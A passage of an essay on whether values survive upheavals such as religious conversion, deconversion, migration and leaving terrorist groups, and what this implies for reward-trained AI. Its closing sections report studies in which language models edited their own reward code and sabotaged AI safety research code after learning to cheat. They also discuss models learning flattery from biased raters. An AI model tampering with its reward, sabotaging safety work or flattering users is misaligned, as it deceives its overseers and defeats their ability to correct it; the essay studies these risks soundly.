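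Values can be stable in more than one sense. Suppose three people rate tradition at 1, 3 and 5, and three years later at 3, 5 and 7. Their order is the same and each rating has risen by two points, so the correlation between the two sets of ratings is 1, but all three people now care much more about tradition. A high correlation therefore doesn't rule out value drift, since everyone may have drifted together.

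In *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, Vecchione, Spagnolo and Daniel followed 465 high-school students from age 15 to 18. For individual values, the correlation over the three years ranged from 0.30 for freedom of action to 0.56 for obeying rules. The researchers also compared each student's whole ranking of values at the start and end of the three years, and the average correlation was 0.66. But most people put kindness above power, so even two strangers will have fairly similar rankings. After the researchers removed what the students had in common, the correlation fell to 0.45.

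These figures understate how stable values are, because no questionnaire is perfectly accurate. If the scores of students who took the test twice in one week correlated at only 0.7, a correlation of 0.56 over three years would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.8. People's liking for giving consistent answers might explain some of this stability but not all of it, since *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values* found that ratings by people who knew the participants were just as stable over three years as the participants' own.

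People's most important values also change least. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) found this in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, whereas traits were about equally stable whether they were strong or weak. A limit at the top of the scale probably doesn't explain the difference, because it should have made strong traits look more stable too. The finding fits the cost claim if people feel most strongly about the values they rank highest. Conflict among a person's values may make them less stable. In 13 pooled samples of 7,126 people in seven cultures, values changed more in people whose priorities did not fit together in the usual way.

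### Before and after conversion

*In Search of the Psychological Antecedents and Consequences of Christian Conversion*, by Hui, Cheung and colleagues, is one of the few studies to measure people's values before they converted. It followed 455 non-Christian Chinese people in Hong Kong and Macau, 46 of whom became Protestants within about three years. It compared these converts with 92 people who were Christians throughout and 92 who never were, all of similar age, education and income.

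The future converts had much the same values and traits at the start as those who never converted. The only belief that clearly predicted conversion was that there is just one true religion, and people who already held it had about 19 times the odds of becoming Christian.

The last column below gives the share of the variation in people's changes explained by which of the three groups they were in.

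| Measure | What happened to the converts | Share explained (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | Rose towards the Christians' level | 5.7 |
| Achievement | Fell more steeply than in the other groups | 4.0 |
| Benevolence | Rose, while it fell in both other groups | 3.8 |
| Conformity | Fell | 3.5 |
| Power | Hardly changed, while it rose among non-believers | 3.5 |
| Stress | Fell most | 6.9 |
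| Anxiety | Fell most | 3.9 |

Conversion therefore explains little of why some people's values changed more than others'. The converts' benevolence rose by an average of about 0.43 standard deviations of the individual changes, which is noticeable but far from a complete transformation. Their personalities changed no differently from other people's. In an earlier study that Hui and colleagues cite, converts and their friends recalled that the converts had become calmer, more outgoing and more conscientious. The contrast suggests that some of this reported improvement came from how people remembered the past.

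The evidence for the value changes is also fairly weak. Hui and colleagues tested ten values, and each test had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. Only the rise in tradition remains after a strict correction for this. But tradition was one of the two values the questionnaire measured worst, because people's answers to the different questions about it were barely consistent. The fall in conformity was the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They suggest that people must be willing to stand out to become Christians in a secular city, and that conformity might rise again as converts settle into a church.

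A much larger Dutch survey found even less change, although it tracked traits and well-being rather than values. *Psychological change before and after religious conversion and deconversion* (Bleidorn, Lenhausen and colleagues, 2024) identified 181 people who became Christians and 450 who stopped being Christians among about 20,000 adults. Neither group became more or less happy. As conversion approached, people prayed more and went to church more often, but their belief in God did not grow. They seem to have started living as believers before they were convinced, as recruits to cults often do.

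### Migration, war and economic crisis

Moving to another country changes more of a person's life than changing churches usually does. In 2014 Anat Bardi and colleagues reported on police recruits, psychology and business students, and Poles who had moved to Britain. Each group arrived with values that already suited its new setting, so people had partly chosen a life that fitted what they cared about. The migrants' values showed the clearest signs of further change.

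Some of this change may not last. Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and colleagues surveyed people of Finnish descent in Russia before and after they moved to Finland. In the first year, the migrants came to care more about universalism and security and less about power and achievement. By the following year, their values had begun to move back. This rebound, as the researchers called it, is what the cost claim would predict if the move had pushed people away from their usual priorities. But the migrants had also had time to get used to Finland, and security may no longer have been a pressing concern there.

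Researchers rarely have measurements from before a war, because wars are hard to predict. Economic crises are easier to study. Florencia Sortheix and colleagues used surveys from 16 European countries to compare young people before and after the financial crisis of 2008. Security, tradition and benevolence became more important to young people, while hedonism and stimulation became less important. Each survey questioned different people, so the results don't show how much any one person changed.

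### Values that outlast a religion

*Religious residue* (2021), by Daryl Van Tongeren, Nathan DeWall and colleagues, tested whether people who lose their faith soon resemble people who never had any, as they should if doctrine alone kept a believer's values in place. The first of its three studies surveyed 3,071 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong, about a fifth of whom used to be religious. The second surveyed another 1,626 people in the same places, and the third used data from 31,604 New Zealanders.

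Young (2020), in *People who have lost their religion show “residues” of religious past*, describes studies in which former believers came between current believers and people who had never believed on many measures, including how helpful they said they were. In the second study, participants could also give some of their payment to Save the Children. Current believers gave the most, and former believers gave more than people who had never been religious. But when the researchers asked for extra time instead of money, former believers were no more generous than the never religious. Young also points out that the researchers had asked about religion first, which may have reminded former believers of how they used to think they should behave. In New Zealand, people who left their religion usually kept volunteering, though many people who had never been religious volunteered too.

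*No Longer Religious, but Still Spending Money Religiously*, by two of the same researchers, DeWall and Van Tongeren, combined three studies with 2,214 participants. The results suggest that former believers still like religious products more than people who never believed do.

The best evidence about values comes from a survey in which the same young Americans answered questions four times between adolescence and their mid-to-late twenties. Schwadel, Hardy and colleagues (2021), in *The values of religious nones, dones, and sacralized Americans*, used Schwartz's ten values. People who had left a religion cared less about security, conformity and tradition than those who stayed, but more than those who had never been religious. The difference in benevolence between leavers and the never religious could have been due to chance. Gayman (2021), in *‘Residue effect’*, adds that former believers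 put more weight on self-direction, hedonism and achievement than people who had never been religious. This may be because they were enjoying freedoms that the others had always had.

Former believers can score between current believers and the never religious even if nobody's values change. Suppose that devout teenagers rate tradition at 6, lukewarm ones at 4.5 and non-religious ones at 4. If only the lukewarm leave and all the ratings stay the same, the leavers will still score between the other two groups ten years later. Many leavers probably were lukewarm. *Morality, Spirituality, and Residual Religion* (2026) surveyed 1,304 American adults, and only 20 per cent of the former believers said that they had once been deeply committed. It found no residue of religion in values concerned with cooperation, such as loyalty to family. But current believers did not differ from the never religious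 on these values either, so former believers had no difference to retain.

The differences between former believers and people who were never religious seem to shrink over time, which is a stronger sign that religion still influences people after they leave. *Religious Identity and Morality* (2021) reports three studies in which former believers' moral judgements again fell between those of current believers and the never religious, and it suggests that this effect may erode. According to *Faith still shapes morals and values even after people are 'done'*, an article in The Conversation by two of the researchers, people's values come to resemble those of the never religious more as time passes after they leave. If the difference came entirely from the kind of people who leave, it would have no obvious reason to shrink.

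### Whether feeling or habit keeps the old values

One explanation for the residue is that feeling keeps the old values in place. A woman who grew up in a strict church learned to feel shame at some things and warmth at others, and becoming convinced that God doesn't exist need not change those feelings. Former believers fall between the other groups on moral purity, as this explanation would predict, since purity judgments depend partly on disgust. Fear may also persist. Van Tongeren, Brady and colleagues discuss negative religious beliefs that linger in people who have left their faith in *To Hell With the Devil* (2024).

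The other explanation is that she still lives much as she did before. She volunteers at the same food bank and sees her parents every Sunday, and they would be upset if she mocked what they believe. If so, her values would fade as she moved away and made new friends, whatever she felt.

The fading over time fits either explanation. Under the learning rule described earlier, a former believer's shame at drinking alcohol should weaken each time she has a drink and nothing bad happens. But over the same years she is also likely to lose touch with people from her old church. The residue is strongest among former evangelicals, who tend to have taken part in more religious activities. This doesn't separate the explanations either, because someone who goes to church three times a week acquires strong feelings as well as habits and friends. To separate them, researchers would need to take people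 who left the same church and felt the same shame, and compare those who stayed in town with those who moved away.

People who leave a religion may also keep some of its doctrine. Van Tongeren notes in the John Templeton Foundation's *Here's How Religion Imprints Us Even When We Walk Away* that some Americans stopped calling themselves evangelicals after the 2016 election but may still have believed in God. If they still value tradition, their remaining belief could explain it without feeling or habit.

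Others who left may have changed their minds about religion because of a value they already held. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 78 per cent of Americans without a religion said an important reason they had none was that they could be moral without one. Those in this group who used to be religious may care about being good as much as they did before.

### Leaving violent movements

Terrorism researchers distinguish *disengagement* (no longer taking part in violence) from *deradicalization* (giving up the beliefs that justified it). The psychologist John Horgan interviewed 29 former members of violent movements for *Walking Away from Terrorism* (2009). Almost all had disengaged, but he did not think most had deradicalized.

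The reasons people give for leaving help explain this. Mary Beth Altier and colleagues (2017) analyzed 87 autobiographical accounts by former members of terrorist groups. The writers cited problems with the group more often than the attractions of life outside it or a change in their beliefs. They had lost faith in its strategy, quarrelled with its leaders, disliked their daily tasks or burned out. Someone can leave for any of these reasons and still think the cause is just. Like converts' accounts, these were written after the outcome was known, and they underrepresent people who left quietly, who seldom write memoirs.

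Relationships outside the group can give members something to lose. In 2001 the terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman reported a Palestinian general's account of how the Palestine Liberation Organization retired the men of Black September, the unit that attacked the 1972 Munich Olympics. It introduced them to young women and offered money, a flat and a job to those who married, with a bonus for a baby. Later it tested them by asking them to travel abroad on peaceful business. All of them reportedly refused because they feared being arrested and losing their families. The general is the only source, so the story may be exaggerated. Even if it is accurate, it shows only that the men had become unwilling to take risks, and they may still have admired the attack.

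The Basque separatist group ETA provides a clearer example of the difference between a changed value and a changed belief about how to serve it. Fernando Reinares (2011) interviewed 35 former members. Some had left because Spain had become a democracy and the Basque Country had gained its own government, so they no longer thought violence was necessary. They may still have wanted independence as much as before but concluded that there was now a better way to pursue it. If a member had instead come to think that a Spanish policeman's life mattered too much to take even for independence, his values would have changed. An interviewer could try to find out which had changed by asking whether he would support bombings if they were certain to win independence.

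Other leavers have rejected a movement's values but can't get rid of the feelings they learned in it. Pete Simi and colleagues (2017) interviewed 89 former white supremacists in the United States. Many described hatred that came back against their will, sometimes years after they had left, and some compared it to an addiction. However, a former racist who still feels hatred has a reason to tell an interviewer that it isn't really his.

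## What the cases imply for machines trained by reward

A woman who loses her faith usually goes on loving her children. If that love is why she keeps returning to the same concerns, her case is weak evidence that an AI system would keep its values through an equally deep change in belief. The system may have no affection, pain or pity to hold those values in place.

Many AI systems do have a reward signal, however. In *reinforcement learning*, a person or a program scores what the system does, and a training procedure adjusts the system so that highly scored behaviour becomes more likely. This can change what the system seeks whether or not it feels anything. People receive reward signals throughout their lives, but developers usually stop training a system before they release it, so reward can no longer correct or corrupt its values after release.

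### If feeling is a weak anchor

If feeling only weakly holds human values in place, a machine loses little by lacking it. But then either people's values are less secure than they seemed, or something other than feeling keeps them stable.

Nobody has real figures for how often people keep their values through an upheaval, or how often they do so only because of feeling, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose 90 of every 100 people keep their values, 70 of them only because of feeling. A machine that resembled people in everything except feeling would keep its values 20 times in 100. If feeling made the difference for only 10 people, the machine would keep its values 80 times. But the evidence that feeling is weak might also show that only 50 people in 100 keep their values. If feeling still made the difference for 10 of them, the machine would keep its values only 40 times.

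The machine might also lack whatever else keeps people's values stable. A former believer may hold on to her old values partly because her parents would be upset if she mocked them. People also have a reason to support protecting the weak, because they live among others of roughly equal strength and may need that protection later. A very powerful AI system would have neither of these reasons to keep its values.

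However, some feelings helped cause the failures. Cult recruiters win over lonely people with affection. This would not work on a machine that could not be lonely, but it might work on one that developers had trained to please its users.

Most writers who compare human and machine values reason from everyday life or from drug use. They do not discuss firing squads, cults or converts, so applying their theories to those cases requires inferences they have not made.

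### Whether reward becomes the goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that a machine trained by reward will probably not come to want reward above all else. He gave the example of someone eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward signal, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the meal, such as "the shop is nearby" or "it will be fun to see everyone." Few of those thoughts are about reward, so the person comes to want pizza and company.

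A robot that gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin would learn to care about tidying. It might later work out that pressing a button delivers the reward directly. But training has not given it a desire for reward, and pressing the button would turn it into a robot that no longer tidied, so it would not press it.

Turner thought most people avoid a life of artificial reward because they already care about things such as their dogs and don't want to become someone who doesn't. Some theorems guarantee that a learner will end up with the most rewarding behaviour, but Turner pointed out that their conditions don't hold in real life, where nobody is forced to travel across the world to try cocaine. He conceded that people care about reward to some extent, and thought most would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure.

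Critics who accept Turner's main point reply that training can make a system seek reward even if it didn't before. If the system finds a shortcut to the reward by accident, training strengthens whatever led it there. A person can refuse an electrode in the brain's reward circuits, but once it is in place, learning will make them want to keep it. On this view, people become addicted when they fail to foresee what a drug will do to them. Turner partly allowed for this by advising that the reward button be kept away from a machine until it could understand the consequences, just as parents keep cocaine out of a crib.

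If both sides are right, people's values protect them best before the first dose. Even then the protection is limited, since many American soldiers tried heroin in Vietnam. The theory better explains why some addicts disown their cravings. Reward strengthens particular actions in particular situations, so a drug can create a powerful urge without erasing what the person learned to care about elsewhere. Redish's model, in which every dose raises the drug's estimated worth, explains the urge but not why the addict disowns it.

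Turner's argument also implies that people are likely to reject a doctrine if they can see it would make them stop caring about their families. Recruits to the Unification Church rarely faced that choice, because they made friends first and each further step was small. Developers could unintentionally change a machine's values in the same way, through many small updates.

Turner later narrowed his claims. In November 2022 he corrected his description of exactly what reward strengthens, and in September 2023 he added that the essay is about methods that adjust a system's behaviour directly, without using a model of the world to plan.

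Later experiments showed that machines can learn to interfere with the reward itself. In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues trained a language model on a series of tasks where it could cheat, beginning with flattery. They then gave it a new task where it could edit the code that calculated its reward, which it had not been trained to do. It rarely did so, in 45 of 32,768 trials, but a model without the earlier training never did so in 100,000 trials.

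What a machine learns from a reward can also depend on how its instructions describe the behaviour. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also sabotaged code for AI safety research in 12 per cent of trials. When its training instructions said cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Similarly, a commander's explanation of nausea can change what a man concludes from being sick.

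### Reward as evidence that can mislead

De Font-Reaulx starts from a puzzle about reward. Reward has to be simple enough for the brain to produce innately, yet people pursue complicated things such as science and love. If reward consists of built-in signals for food, sex and injury, the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that triggers the pleasant ones. If it consists of achieving goals, such as seeing one's children flourish, we still have to explain how people learned those goals.

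This is why he treats the built-in signals only as evidence, which the mind uses to estimate a quantity he calls *basic value*. This quantity need not correspond to anything real. For example, he imagines a man called Kurt who pursues holiness, and whose behaviour makes sense even if nothing is holy.

The theory can explain why an addict disowns a craving. It can't so easily explain why the judgement of Levy's addict shifts when he takes heroin, since he has learned nothing new about the drug. The theory also predicts that when people hold a doctrine, reflection can mislead them as well as correct them. A believer like Kurt might never encounter evidence against his doctrine, because nobody can observe whether an act is holy.

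De Font-Reaulx concludes that a rational machine that treated reward as evidence about what it was trying to estimate would not tamper with its reward, because it would be fabricating that evidence. But in the standard theory of reinforcement learning, reward is both what the machine learns from and what it aims to maximize, so developers would have to depart from that theory to build a machine that treats reward only as evidence.

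A biased score could mislead even a machine that treats reward as evidence of which answers are better. Suppose a candid answer is really worth 7 and a flattering one 4, but human raters give them average scores of 6 and 8. After ten ratings, the machine's estimate of which is better will be rough, but after 10,000 it will favour flattery with near certainty. To correct the mistake, it would need other evidence that its raters overrate flattery.

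### The wish for approval

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, thinks other people's opinions are central to what people value. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he proposes that people have an innate *approval reward*, which makes a person feel good when a friend pays attention to them and seems pleased. Imagining the friend's reaction gives a weaker version of this reward, and in *Social drives 2* (2025) he guesses that a typical person might seek it 10,000 times a day.

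He argues that people mostly endorse the desires that would impress their friends and idols. If a woman's friends admire reading, she will see an evening with a book as what she really wanted and a long walk as a lapse caused by restlessness. If they admired walking, she would probably think the reverse.

Byrnes thinks the desire for approval, one of the strongest human feelings, does little to keep values stable. A machine that planned to cure cancer would try to keep that goal, because losing it would make success less likely. The desire for approval creates little such pressure, so people tend to welcome a change of heart if their friends would admire it. He adds that it can mildly lock values in, because what people value also affects whom they admire. A machine without human feelings might therefore hold its values more firmly than people do, but Byrnes expects such a machine to be ruthless.

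Byrnes also describes a *sympathy reward*, which makes a friend's suffering unpleasant. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he points out that this gives people a reason to help, but also to look away or persuade themselves that the friend is fine. They may come to see the sufferer as an enemy, and then the suffering starts to feel good. He suggests that people keep paying attention to suffering friends partly because they enjoy the thought that others would admire their compassion.

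Approval can sustain kindness in a group that admires it. But Byrnes notes that people may learn to be honest or ruthless depending on whose opinion they care about, and that they also seek approval by punishing those who break the group's norms.

He does not apply this to massacres, but it fits them well. Policemen in Battalion 101 who refused to shoot met with contempt, so the wish for approval that may have encouraged restraint in Hamburg now encouraged killing. Major Trapp had also tried to redirect the men's empathy by reminding them that bombs were falling on women and children in Germany. The idea also fits the Rwandans who attacked Tutsi in a group but hid them when alone, if imagined approval is weaker than real approval.

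The evidence for an innate approval reward is still thin. Byrnes attributes both rewards to a single brain circuit in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), but nobody has identified the cells involved. In *To Be Right or To Belong*, Mauter and Liljeholm had people play an economic game in which making money conflicted with agreeing with the group. If agreement were rewarding in itself, players should have come to like other features of the game that accompanied it, but the study found no evidence of this. However, it is a weak test of approval reward, because agreeing with strangers in a game is very different from impressing a friend.

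People can also learn through rewards to care about someone. USC Dornsife describes an experiment in which participants came to care more about a person after researchers linked that person's happiness to rewards for the participants. The effect lasted after the rewards stopped. Groups that share their successes, including groups of killers, might build attachment in the same way.

Byrnes expects that future machines trained mainly by reinforcement will lack approval reward unless programmers build it in, and nobody yet knows how to do that. Language models already behave somewhat as if they had it, because they learned to imitate people. He takes no position on whether they will keep doing so as they improve, so his prediction doesn't cover the AI systems most people now use.

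Programmers who build approval reward into a machine would have to decide whose approval counts. A commenter on Byrnes's essay reported replacing the people whose approval they used to imagine with a fictional character of their own choosing. The commenter reported soon feeling proud of acting in their own interest and being hardly affected by the deaths of loved ones. One anonymous account is weak evidence, but a machine that could edit its own code might make such a change much more easily than a person could.

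### Learned concepts and an accident of evolution

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher with a background in neuroscience, gives innate feelings a smaller role. He thinks human values are mainly concepts people absorb from their culture through language, and that the brain's reward system attaches good or bad feelings to them. If people keep hearing a new idea alongside ideas they already like, some of the good feeling spreads to the new idea. Hunger and danger still produce strong reward signals, but people in comfortable circumstances receive few of them, so they rely more on what their culture has taught them.

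This would explain how a doctrine can change what people value without weakening their capacity for pity. It also suggests that addicts are often in conflict with themselves because a drug produces reward signals strong enough to compete with the values they have learned.

Millidge is fairly hopeful about machines. A system that learns from human writing should acquire human concepts of value. Developers would then have to train it to act on them, which may be harder. Himmler understood pity well enough to warn his officers about it, and such a system will also learn his idea of decency.

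In 2023 Millidge argued that empathy arises naturally when a brain learns to predict rewards. Byrnes disagrees in *Against empathy-by-default*, arguing that brains easily learn to respond differently to somewhat similar things, such as tofu and feta. Football fans' reactions to a rival supporter's pain differed from their reactions to a fellow supporter's, which is consistent with his objection.

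Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Human Values Are Contingent*, also doubt that machines will develop empathy by default. They guess that early humans predicted one another by using their own brains as a model, and that doing so affected their own feelings, which is why people wince when they see someone else drop a rock on a toe. A machine does not start with a humanlike body or brain, so it has to learn about people from the outside.

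Even if the policemen at Józefów winced, most of them still killed, so a machine's inability to wince might matter less than this argument implies. But wincing may keep many other people from ever hurting anyone, and studies of killers don't include those people.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that human kindness also depended on particular ideas. They think the Christian belief that all people are equal before God helped end slavery, and they are not confident that people would have rejected slavery without it. If they are right, doctrine extended people's sympathy in this case instead of overruling it. But many slave owners were Christians, so the belief was not enough by itself.

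They also see the wide variation in human values as a bad sign, since engineers need a process that gives the same result every time. Other researchers find the variation encouraging. Picking the kindest of 1,000 people takes only about ten halvings of the group, so developers who understood what makes people kind might be able to strengthen those causes a good deal. The Rwandan killers who hid their friends complicate this hope. Their kindness varied from one hour to the next, so the kindest person in one situation may not be the kindest in another.

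### Fanatics who might not change their minds

Comparing machines with people in this way assumes that human values are good ones for a machine to have. Althaus and colleagues challenge this assumption in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*. They define fanatics as people who are absolutely certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means necessary. By their count, fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, though they acknowledge that several classifications are debatable. They infer that the worst outcomes might come from AI systems that faithfully serve such people rather than from systems that escape human control.

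They also surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries about punishment, and analyzed the 1,084 who met their inclusion criteria. The table shows how many people agreed with each statement, said that the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain forever, and thought that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved this.

| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan (per cent) | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey (per cent) |
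|---|---|---|
| If hell did not exist, we should create it | 11–14 | 19–25 |
| The world should have a system that makes deserving people suffer forever | 8–11 | 19–24 |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11 | 16–23 |

These are online samples, and many participants gave contradictory answers. Participants also gave up nothing by agreeing with a statement about hell, and Althaus and colleagues hope that few would act on their answers.

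Some researchers have proposed that an AI system should do what its user would want after learning more and thinking longer. Althaus and colleagues doubt that this would make a fanatic's wishes safe. Someone who believes he already has God's final word may regard any change of mind as heresy, and if he could become the person he wished to be, he might become more zealous. They imagine a theocratic ruler who has overseen torture and executions and gains control of a superintelligent machine in 2040. If the machine told him the truth, he would learn that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. To spare him this pain, the machine might instead reshape the world to match his beliefs.

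The survey recorded people's immediate answers, so it does not test whether fanatics would keep their values after reflection. People who had years to reconsider are better evidence. Zhang Hongbing came to condemn what he had done to his mother, and some members of ETA concluded that violence was no longer necessary. But China and Spain had also changed by then, so we can't tell how much their own reflection contributed. Althaus and colleagues accept that many fanatics can reform. Their argument holds even if only a few would not, provided that one of those few controlled a sufficiently powerful machine.

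They also worry that fanatics could use AI to make their values permanent, so stability is not always desirable. The woman who loses her faith and still loves her children is a reassuring example because most people approve of the value she kept. But if a policeman still defended the shootings at Józefów 20 years later, his values would have been just as stable.
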